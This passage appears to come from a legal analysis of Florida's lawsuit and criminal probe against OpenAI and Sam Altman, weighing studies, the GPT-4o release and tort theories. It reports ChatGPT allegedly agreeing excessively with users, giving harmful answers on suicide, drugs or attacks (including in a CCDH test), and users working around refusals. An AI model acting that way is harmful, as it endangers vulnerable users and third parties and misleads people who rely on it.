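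Florida accurately reports that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But it presents this as support for research on teenage addiction, even though the participants were adults with an average age of about 40. The researchers also did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. They adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

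The complaint doesn't mention that, on average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialized slightly less with other people. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so neither change can be firmly attributed to ChatGPT.

The researchers tested Florida's theory about humanlike design more directly, and the results were mixed. People assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text, as the theory would predict. But among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, users of either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. These advantages faded with heavier use. Fang and colleagues concluded that a more humanlike design does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes.

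### Effects on memory and thinking

Florida alleges that ChatGPT also physically harms its users' minds and is "destroying users' ability to learn". The state's main evidence is a small study of brain activity. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups that wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without any tools. Each person completed three sessions. Eighteen then completed a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had worked without tools could use it.

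The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical signals through the scalp. They found that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning the least coordination between signals from different parts of the brain. These participants also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

The state reports that brain activity "was almost halved" and that 83% of the people who used AI could not recall a passage from the essay they had just finished. The first claim confuses connectivity with activity. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.

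The 83% figure comes from early sessions, according to *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a study of how students use AI. Each group had 18 people, so the figure represents about 15 of them. Someone who can't quote a sentence may also still remember the argument, and being unable to quote a sentence is hardly surprising if ChatGPT wrote it.

Stanković and colleagues also estimate that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and they found inconsistencies in how it reported its results. They note that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used nothing. If relying on any outside tool weakened memory, the search engine users should have done worse too. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* likewise reported that scientists had warned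 against reading too much into the experiment.

None of this makes Florida's concern about learning unreasonable. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* reports another experiment, with 117 participants, in which people who used ChatGPT wrote the highest-scoring essays but did not learn correspondingly more. This result is more relevant to education than an EEG reading because the experiment measured learning separately from essay quality. However, it covered only one task and cannot show lasting cognitive decline.

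Florida also cites a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University as proof that excessive AI use weakens judgment and critical thinking. The survey asked office workers and other professionals to estimate their own mental effort. Their answers could show that people think less about some tasks when they use AI, but not that they have lost the ability to think.

### The release of GPT-4o

The complaint's most specific allegation about safety testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the release to beat a Google announcement by one day and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation. The state says Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. An unnamed employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

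The complaint supports its claim of a compressed schedule with an admission from OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". But Florida gives no clear source for its claim that Altman personally refused to allow more time. Raine's parents made the same allegation in their 2025 lawsuit, but repeating it does not strengthen it, and Florida would need a witness or a document to prove it.

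When the *Washington Post* first reported the criticism in July 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety, although the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that one week had been enough to complete the tests. OpenAI also said it had held back some of the model's audio and video functions for further safety work.

Florida faces another difficulty because OpenAI's preparedness team tested for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not long conversations with a suicidal teenager. More time for those tests might not have revealed the behavior Florida alleges in Raine's case. The state would have a stronger argument if it could show that the deadline also cut short tests related to self-harm or emotional dependence, or that OpenAI missed warning signs in the 11 months between the release and Raine's death.

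Florida claims in a footnote that the rushed review led two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to leave the company. Both left within days of the release, but Leike's public criticism, quoted in the complaint, was more general. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Altman's alleged conduct

Florida presents the GPT-4o release as part of a longer pattern of dishonesty by Altman. Most of its account comes from a *New Yorker* article of April 2026, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people. Three allegations relate directly to safety:

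- In December 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. The board asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them.
- In 2023, he said that the company's lawyers had advised that a new model did not need a safety review. OpenAI's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
- OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI, but the team received only 1% to 2%.

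These allegations, if proven, would help Florida connect Altman personally with weak safety practices, which the state needs to do to hold him liable alongside the companies. Only the first two concern reviews of OpenAI's products. The third is about research into future AI systems and has little to do with whether ChatGPT was safe for consumers in Florida.

The state has some sworn evidence of the broader pattern. Sutskever gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, and former board member Tasha McCauley testified in the same case, describing a "toxic culture of lying". Their sworn accounts are stronger evidence than anonymous remarks in a magazine, although both witnesses had lost a bitter dispute with Altman.

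That dispute peaked on November 17, 2023, when the board fired Altman for not being "candid in his communications". It reinstated him four days later, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Florida treats the firing as evidence of a safety problem. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety. Florida replies that the investigators never wrote a report, which would make OpenAI's summary difficult to check.

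Altman rejected the attacks on his honesty when he testified in the Musk trial in May 2026, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". In an April 2025 interview that Florida quotes, he defended releasing models early, arguing that companies learn to make AI safe by deploying it gradually "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida says the interview took place on the day Raine died.

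The complaint also alleges that employees at Altman's first company, Loopt, twice tried to remove him, and that colleagues at Y Combinator, the startup investor he later ran, accused him of lying. These allegations may influence public opinion, but they will probably play little part in a trial because Florida's rules of evidence generally do not let a plaintiff use past misconduct just to suggest that someone behaved the same way again.

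Florida has better evidence that OpenAI and Altman knew of some risks. OpenAI warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model could give advice on committing crimes. In July 2025, Altman said that some young people relied on ChatGPT for every decision and that this "feels really bad", O'Brien and Ortutay reported. These statements also weaken Florida's claim that the defendants made "no effort" to tell the public about the dangers, although a sentence in a technical report does little to warn parents.

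### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025. It soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, many of whom had objected to losing it, but removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, almost four months before Florida sued. Florida links GPT-4o to Raine, Brooks, Enneking, Nelson and Van Rootselaar.

Fang, Bean and the broadcasters all tested GPT-4o, and CCDH probably did too. That makes the complaint's evidence less informative about the current ChatGPT, though it does not affect OpenAI's responsibility for earlier harm. Florida wants orders that would govern future products, so it will need newer evidence to show that the same problems continue.

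When CCDH tested both models on 120 prompts, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%), according to Futurism. A gap of 11 answers could be due to chance, so the test does not establish that GPT-5 was more dangerous, but it does suggest that replacing GPT-4o had not solved the problem. OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT itself, and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October 2025, including better detection of distress and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models.

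OpenAI has also changed how it treats teenagers. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after Raine's parents sued, and an age prediction tool in January 2026. By June it was placing users in a more protective version of ChatGPT when it was unsure of their age, according to a statement Florida Phoenix reported. CCDH's original test predates all these measures, so it cannot show whether they work.

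Florida's criticism of the parental controls is more current. The controls work only if a family chooses to link a teenager's account to a parent's, and even then OpenAI alerts parents only in "limited situations". The state also alleges that parents cannot see what information their child has given ChatGPT.

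## The negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance claims

Florida's consumer protection statute does not cover deaths and injuries, so the state relies on Counts V to X to make OpenAI pay for them. These six counts are based mostly on common law and take up about ten pages of an 83-page complaint. They incorporate the factual allegations but do not themselves name any injured Floridian.

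OpenAI may have answered the complaint in state court or moved to dismiss it, but no public report of either has appeared. Coverage after the remand, such as Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), has focused on the state's injunction motion. Other cases and Florida law are the best guide to the company's likely defenses.

### Negligence and gross negligence

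To win on Count V, Florida must prove that the defendants owed a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the defendants designed an unsafe product, did not test it enough and failed to warn of its risks, and that this caused mental and emotional harm, violence and death in Florida.

The complaint alleges that the defendants voluntarily assumed a duty of care as a condition of "the privilege of selling" ChatGPT in Florida, which is odd because the state does not require a license to offer a chatbot. The state has a better argument in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that people whose activities create a general and foreseeable risk to others have a duty to take precautions.

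Judge Anne Conway applied *McCain* to a chatbot company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Orlando. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the app Character.AI. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for basing a duty on the company's control of its app rather than on custody of her son. But Conway found a duty because the company had allegedly released the app knowing its risks and could control them. The same reasoning fits OpenAI well, at least for harm to users, because it can change ChatGPT whenever it likes. Whether OpenAI owes a duty to people whom a user attacks is a separate dispute in the shooting cases.

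Causation will be harder to prove. OpenAI can argue that a suicide or killing was caused by the person's own decision, not by ChatGPT. Florida would have to show that the chatbot contributed substantially to the death and that the death was foreseeable. It can try to show this for one person with complete chat logs, but Count V seeks damages for the whole state without identifying whose injuries it includes.

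Count VI alleges gross negligence, which also requires Florida to show a clear and present danger, awareness of it, and conscious disregard for the consequences. The state's main example is the allegedly rushed release of GPT-4o.

Florida courts have described ordinary negligence as conduct that might possibly injure someone, and gross negligence as conduct that probably will. OpenAI can point out that only a tiny share of conversations end in violence. Florida could answer that some deaths were close to certain with so many users. That answer is reasonable, but the state needs evidence that OpenAI understood this particular danger when it released the model.

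Count VI matters mainly because gross negligence can justify punitive damages. Florida law does not let a plaintiff claim them until a judge has seen evidence that supports them, so Counts VI to VIII only reserve the right to claim them. The complaint's final list of requests still includes punitive damages. It also includes treble damages, which neither FDUTPA nor Florida's common law normally provides. OpenAI could ask the judge to strike both requests.

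### Whose injuries the state can claim for

Florida seeks damages for harm to "the State of Florida and its citizens", which are two different claims. The state may have spent its own money on policing or medical care, but an injured resident's claim normally belongs to that resident.

The complaint asserts that the attorney general may bring common law claims "as the public interest requires". A federal appeals court used almost the same words in *Florida ex rel. Shevin v. Exxon* (1976), when it let an earlier Florida attorney general sue oil companies for the losses of state agencies and local governments without their authorization. But he did not seek to recover the losses of private people.

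States can also sue as *parens patriae*, or guardian of their residents. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that a state suing this way in federal court needs an interest of its own, such as the general health of its population, beyond the interests of particular people. Florida's courts do not have to follow that rule when deciding who may sue in them, but a state's interest in public health is still a good reason for an order against a dangerous practice and a weaker one for collecting a particular resident's medical costs.

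FDUTPA expressly allows the state to recover other people's losses, but it excludes personal injuries. The common law counts have no such exclusion, but they also don't expressly allow the state to recover other people's losses, which leaves a gap in Florida's case. Deaths are a further problem because Florida's Wrongful Death Act gives the claim to the personal representative of the dead person's estate.

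Florida's most realistic claim for damages is therefore probably for its own spending. The state has recovered money this way before. In 1994 its legislature made it easier to recover Medicaid costs from tobacco companies, which settled with the state for $11.3 billion in 1997. In Counts V to X, Florida neither relies on that law nor estimates what ChatGPT has cost the state.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

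Counts VII and VIII allege strict product liability, under which Florida would not have to prove carelessness. The Florida Supreme Court adopted it in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), using a standard legal guide that did not define "product" but gave examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. In later cases on extending strict liability, the court has considered the rule's purpose and what other states do.

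Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. They rejected strict liability claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge ruled that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit brought by a person hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff said the app had distracted the driver, so the claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

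Conway relied on this distinction in *Garcia*, holding that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, humanlike mannerisms, and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained about what the characters had said about sex and suicide. Conway allowed the product claims to proceed, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

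A Florida judge who followed Conway would probably sort the state's allegations about ChatGPT like this:

| Allegation | Design or content? |
|---|---|
| Inadequate age checks | Design, as in *Garcia* |
| Use of "I" and imitation of emotion | Design, as in *Garcia* |
| Memory that is on by default | Design |
| Suggestions that prolong a conversation | Mostly design, though the suggestions are also content |
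| Excessive agreement with users | Unclear |
| Advice on suicide, drugs or attacks | Content, unless Florida can trace it to a design choice |

ChatGPT's tendency to agree with users is hard to classify as design or content because OpenAI's training choices affect it, but it appears only in ChatGPT's words. Design and content overlap much more in a chatbot than in the Lyft app. If a judge treats every answer as content, little of the product claim will remain, but Conway's distinction between the two will no longer limit such claims if every answer counts as a result of design.

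OpenAI can also quote Florida's complaint, which says in paragraph 37 that chatbots like ChatGPT "provide an online service". Count IV depends on that description, because COPPA applies to operators of online services. Florida can still argue that ChatGPT is a product, since an app can have features of both a product and a service, and the state may plead alternative theories. But OpenAI can usefully point out that Florida alleges ChatGPT is defective "when it leaves Defendants' control", whereas OpenAI runs it on computers it controls and keeps changing it. The state will have to specify which version was defective, and when.

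Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind both Character.AI and ChatGPT.) Conway left the question open, and OpenAI could give a fuller explanation.

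### What followed the *Garcia* ruling

Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) reports that Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025. The case then settled, along with related cases in other states, before any appeals court could review her reasoning, according to scenarica's *The Warning Label*. Her ruling does not bind the judge in Highlands County. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and nobody has tested them at trial.

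A Politico writer called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman was more skeptical, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope". Neither prediction has been tested because the case settled.

Courts moved similar cases forward in 2026, but the decisions reported so far do not resolve whether ChatGPT is a product. In February, a California Superior Court judge coordinated a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, including those over Adam Raine, Joshua Enneking and Allan Brooks, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title reflects the plaintiffs' allegations and is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Raine's parents, like Florida, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as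 an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal lawsuit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue against OpenAI and Altman. The defendants had argued that the family was already suing them in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Seeborg's rejection of that argument offers little guidance on product liability.

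A March verdict against Meta and YouTube may be more useful to Florida. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found the companies negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, and that courts are still divided over whether such features are products. A negligence claim does not require a product, so Florida could lose Counts VII and VIII on that point and still pursue OpenAI's design choices under Count V.

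### Three tests for a defective design

If ChatGPT is a product, Florida must still prove in Count VII that its design was defective and caused harm. The state pleads three tests:

- **Consumer expectations:** ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another foreseeable way.
- **Risk against benefit:** The dangers of the design outweighed its benefits.
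- **Reasonable alternative design:** OpenAI could have reduced the harm with a different, feasible design.

Florida does not have to meet the third test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, the Florida Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design was available. Plaintiffs can still offer a safer design as evidence.

The consumer expectations test suits Florida best. The state argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". OpenAI's safety marketing supports this argument, because a company's promises shape what people expect from its product. But the word "proactively" limits the argument. The argument fits a teenager who asks for homework help and gradually receives dangerous advice much better than an adult who asks for that advice and works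 around several refusals.

Florida overreaches on the second test. It counts the possible extinction of humanity among ChatGPT's risks because Altman and OpenAI have warned about it, but those warnings were about much more powerful future AI, not a version of ChatGPT that a Floridian used in 2025. The state also argues that the harms outweigh any benefit of having an AI chatbot at all. It would do better to weigh individual features, because OpenAI could easily defend the value of ChatGPT as a whole but would have more trouble explaining why a 13-year-old needs a chatbot that imitates affection.

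On the third test, the state suggests that OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", which is too vague for an engineer to act on. It also says the company should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, but these are management decisions rather than product designs. More specific alternatives would be age checks, stricter limits on conversations about self-harm, or alerts to parents.

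OpenAI has since introduced versions of all three. Florida's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later improvements to prove negligence or other fault. But if the defendant denies that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff can use the improvements to show that it was, so OpenAI may prefer not to dispute feasibility.

### Failure to warn

To win on Count VIII, Florida must prove that OpenAI did not adequately warn of a risk it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time, and that this failure caused harm. Florida says OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence without prompting, or that it could cause cognitive decline or addiction in teenagers.

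The allegation about self-harm is stronger than the one about cognitive decline. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes does not warn parents that the chatbot might discuss suicide methods with their child. But a company has no duty to warn of a danger that science has not established, and the evidence of lasting cognitive decline is limited.

Florida also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Conway explained in *Garcia* that a plaintiff loses on this point if the user ignored an existing warning or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found that sufficient at that stage. Count VIII contains no similar allegation about any parent. Florida could add one by amending the complaint, but it would need testimony from families to win at trial.

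### Fraudulent misrepresentation

For Count IX, Florida must prove that OpenAI made a false statement about an important fact, knew it was false, intended people to act on it, and harmed people who relied on it. Florida bases the count on OpenAI's claims that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and that safety is central to its mission. The state alleges that Florida consumers decided to use ChatGPT because of such claims, and that minors then harmed themselves, became addicted and suffered cognitive decline.

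Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Showing that the company should have known is enough for negligence but not for fraud. For the fraud claim, the state will need evidence that OpenAI did know, such as internal tests showing that the teen protections did not work when the company advertised them.

Florida's court rules, like the federal rules Conway applied to part of Garcia's case, also require a plaintiff claiming fraud to give the details of the alleged deception. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement about teenagers and cites a LinkedIn post as its source, but does not say in Count IX when OpenAI posted it or identify anyone who read it. A parent who signed up before the post appeared cannot have relied on it. This makes Count IX weaker than Count III, which uses some of the same statements but requires only that they were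 likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

### Public nuisance

Count X is potentially the broadest of the six. Florida argues that all the conduct in the first nine counts adds up to a public nuisance, which it defines as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". The state wants a court order to end the nuisance and money to deal with its consequences.

For its public nuisance claim, the state cites two Florida statutes and common law. One statute, section 60.05, lets the attorney general sue to stop nuisances, but it refers to a provision mainly about buildings and other places. A chatbot does not easily fit that description, so the common law claim is probably more important.

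Florida's main obstacle is *Penelas v. Arms Technology, Inc.* (2001), a decision by the Florida District Court of Appeal. Miami-Dade County and its mayor had sued 26 gun manufacturers, three trade associations and two dealers to recover the cost of responding to shootings. They also asked the court to order safer gun designs and changes to how the companies sold guns. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the whole case. It reasoned that the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts, and that judges cannot "enact" regulations "in the guise of injunctive relief".

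The Highlands County judge must follow that decision unless another Florida appeals court has disagreed with it. But OpenAI's situation differs in two ways. A Florida statute allowed only the state legislature, not the county, to regulate guns, and there is no sign that a similar statute stops the attorney general from suing chatbot companies. The court also relied on an earlier case holding that a gun is not defective if it works as the consumer expects, while Florida alleges that ChatGPT did not work as consumers expected.

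A Florida statute also bars state and local agencies from suing gun makers for damages, abatement or an injunction over the lawful design, marketing or sale of guns, according to Giffords' *Immunity Statutes in Florida*. That statute doesn't protect OpenAI. The company can still use the broader reasoning in *Penelas*, because an attorney general has no more power than a county to legislate through a judge. That argument is stronger against orders to redesign ChatGPT than against an order to stop misleading advertising.

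Governments had more success with nuisance claims over opioids, at least in obtaining settlements. They argued that drug makers, distributors and pharmacies had flooded communities with addictive pills and left the public to pay for treatment, policing and overdoses. Florida sued opioid companies in 2018 and later obtained settlements worth more than $3 billion. Those settlements did not establish that Florida's nuisance law covers the sale of a lawful product.

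Appeals courts in other states have been less receptive to public nuisance claims. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance did not cover the making, marketing and sale of lawful products. The Ohio Supreme Court had allowed a nuisance case against gun makers in 2002, but in December 2024 it ruled that the state's product liability statute barred such claims over opioids. Those decisions support OpenAI's position, though they do not bind Florida's courts.

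Even under the public nuisance theory that produced the opioid settlements, Florida would have to show interference with a right the public shares, not just many private injuries. Opioid plaintiffs could point to overdose deaths and treatment costs across whole counties, and to pills spread through illegal resale. Florida alleges "severe economic costs" from ChatGPT but gives no figures, and it describes only two deadly attacks in the state. Those attacks are better evidence of public harm than a subscriber's loss of concentration, because they harmed people who had never agreed to use ChatGPT. New Mexico's $567 million nuisance order against Meta suggests that a judge may accept the theory for an online platform, but Florida will need much more detailed evidence of costs to obtain anything similar.

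### Altman's personal liability

To hold Altman liable under the five counts in this section that name him, Florida must prove that he personally took part in the alleged wrongs, whether or not he was acting for the company. His alleged role in releasing GPT-4o could connect him to the Florida State University shooting, because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The state would still need to prove that a longer review before the release would have prevented the shooting.

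Before a court reaches that question, Florida has to show that its courts have power over Altman, who lives in California. The Florida Supreme Court's decision in *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) is a serious obstacle. The court held that the head of the company behind 7-Eleven did not have to defend a negligence suit in Florida over an attack at one of its stores, because he had made his decisions elsewhere, on the company's behalf. Altman can make the same argument about decisions he made in San Francisco.

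Florida courts recognize an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Count IX would have been the natural place to use it, but the state brought that count only against OpenAI. Florida will probably have to rely on its claim in Count III that Altman knowingly deceived consumers, or show that he did something relevant while in the state.

Garcia conceded that Florida's long-arm statute did not directly reach Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, but argued that the company was their "alter ego". That theory requires proof that shareholders completely dominated a company, misused its separate legal status and caused injury by doing so. Conway did not decide whether Garcia had met this test. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to raise their objection to jurisdiction again after 90 days.

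The alter ego theory looks harder to use against Altman. It applies to shareholders, and he received no equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI also has other major investors and a board that once fired him, so it is difficult to argue that the company had no existence apart from him. If the Florida court dismissed Altman for lack of jurisdiction, the state could continue its case against OpenAI and sue him separately in California, where he lives.

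## The Florida State University shooting: the criminal investigation and the victims' lawsuits

Besides Florida's civil suit, the shooting at Florida State University has led to a murder prosecution, a state criminal investigation of OpenAI and at least four federal lawsuits against the company. The investigation and the lawsuits depend on what the accused gunman and ChatGPT wrote to each other.

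### The shooting and the chat logs

On April 17, 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around the student union on the university's Tallahassee campus. He killed Robert Morales, who ran campus dining, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the food service company Aramark. Reports differ on whether he wounded five people or six.

Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. He pleaded not guilty, according to Newsday (2025). The court first scheduled his trial for November 2025, then moved it to March 2026 and again to October, after his public defender withdrew over a conflict of interest. Chaney (2026) reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that the trial is now due to start in June 2027 and that prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

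Ikner had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about 18 months, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*. Many were ordinary requests for help with homework, exercise and dating. But a lawsuit against OpenAI by Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges that Ikner also discussed loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings, and asked about firearms, news coverage of mass shootings and activity at the student union. On the day of the attack, he allegedly asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university and what would happen to the shooter.

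Joshi acknowledges that ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist. She says it referred him to a suicide hotline only twice, although he asked about suicide many times.

She does not quote any message in which Ikner told ChatGPT that he planned an attack, but argues that the conversations together "would have led any thinking human" to see the danger. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were publicly available elsewhere (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Both descriptions could be accurate. A question about firearms may look harmless by itself and alarming next to questions about school shootings, but the pattern is also much easier to spot among thousands of messages after the attack.

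### The criminal investigation

Uthmeier's original inquiry covered more than the shooting. When he announced it on April 9, 2026, he also raised self-harm by minors and the possibility that China could use OpenAI's data against the United States, according to WUWF's *Uthmeier lauches probe into OpenAI* (2026). The Florida House had recently declined to pass an "AI Bill of Rights" that would have regulated AI companies, so he had to rely mostly on general criminal and consumer law.

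Twelve days later, Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation at a news conference in Tampa. He said the logs showed that ChatGPT had given Ikner "significant advice", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy but said the company was not responsible, Fortune (2026) reported.

Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida Attorney General Uthmeier cited this rule when he announced the investigation, and he said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder".

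That comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element to prove. Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper is guilty only if they consciously intended the crime to take place. A shop assistant who answers a customer's question about a rifle is not guilty of murder just because the customer later kills someone. ChatGPT is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI itself had the required intent. A company normally acquires criminal intent through its employees or other agents, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI read Ikner's messages before the shooting, let alone wanted him to succeed.

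Manslaughter by culpable negligence would avoid this problem because it requires reckless disregard for human life rather than intent to kill. Uthmeier's office did not mention that offense in its announcement, but Florida prosecutors have used it against a company before. In 1999 they charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance contractor, with murder and manslaughter over the ValuJet crash that killed 110 people in the Everglades. They later dropped those charges, and the company pleaded no contest to one hazardous waste offense. In a case against OpenAI, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt not only that the company was negligent to that degree but also that its negligence caused the deaths.

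It is also unclear whether the Office of Statewide Prosecution can bring the case. It can generally handle only crimes that occur in, or affect, at least two of Florida's judicial circuits. The shooting took place in one, and the local state attorney is prosecuting Ikner. The statewide office could argue that OpenAI's conduct affected users across Florida, but it would have to connect that wider conduct to the offense it charged.

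The subpoena suggests that investigators want to know what OpenAI's policies were and who was responsible for them. They demanded:

- policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten themselves or others;
- policies on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes, including when those policies changed;
- organizational charts and lists of ChatGPT employees for three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting;
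- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

These records could show whether OpenAI had a rule for reporting dangerous users and failed to follow it. The published list does not include internal safety tests or records of any review of Ikner's account, either of which would be better evidence of what the company knew. Prosecutors may have requested them separately.

It is unclear how far the investigation has progressed since April. Florida has not announced charges against OpenAI, and there has been no report that it has closed the case.

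### The lawsuits by victims and their families

Joshi sued on May 10, 2026, in federal court in Tallahassee, three weeks before Florida filed its case. Her suit, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, names Ikner and 11 OpenAI entities, but not Altman. The initials in the case number indicate that it went to Judge Mark Walker, who earlier blocked Florida from enforcing its social media law against Snap.

She brings eight counts. One is against Ikner for battery, and another is against all the defendants for damages under Florida's Wrongful Death Act. The other six are against OpenAI alone, for negligence, gross negligence, three forms of product liability, and negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person who is likely to use it dangerously.

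Joshi has a claim that Florida's attorney general probably lacks. Because she represents Chabba's estate, the law clearly allows her to seek damages for his death on behalf of the estate, herself and their two children. She can also try to link a specific death to specific conversations, unlike Florida in its negligence count.

Three other people have sued. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) and Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) are both dated July 14 and name Altman. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). Gourley lives in Pennsylvania and also chose federal court, according to *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026). More suits could follow, because Florida generally allows two years to file negligence and wrongful death claims.

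Joshi's case may have the same jurisdictional problem that sent Mark Walters's defamation suit back to state court. She relies on diversity jurisdiction, and her husband was a citizen of South Carolina. Seven of the OpenAI defendants are limited liability companies, whose citizenship depends on that of their members, but her complaint states only where most of them were formed and do business. If any of these companies has a member who is a citizen of South Carolina, she would have to drop that company from the suit or start again in state court.

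Some of her evidence also fits the shooting poorly. To show gross negligence, she alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT after testers had warned that it "felt off". That warning was about the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, eight days after Chabba died. She also criticizes the testing of several other models, including two that OpenAI released the day before the attack, which could have had little influence on months of conversations.

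### Whether OpenAI had a duty to prevent the attack

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. It argued that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. No ruling has been reported.

Florida law, like that of most states, does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A Florida appeals court refused to follow it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), reasoning that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence and have little control over patients outside a hospital.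 Florida's legislature later required psychiatrists to tell the police when a patient makes a specific threat and seems able and ready to carry it out.

This history favors OpenAI on any duty to warn. If a psychiatrist who knows the patient must report only specific threats, it would be odd to expect more from a company whose software received no explicit threat.

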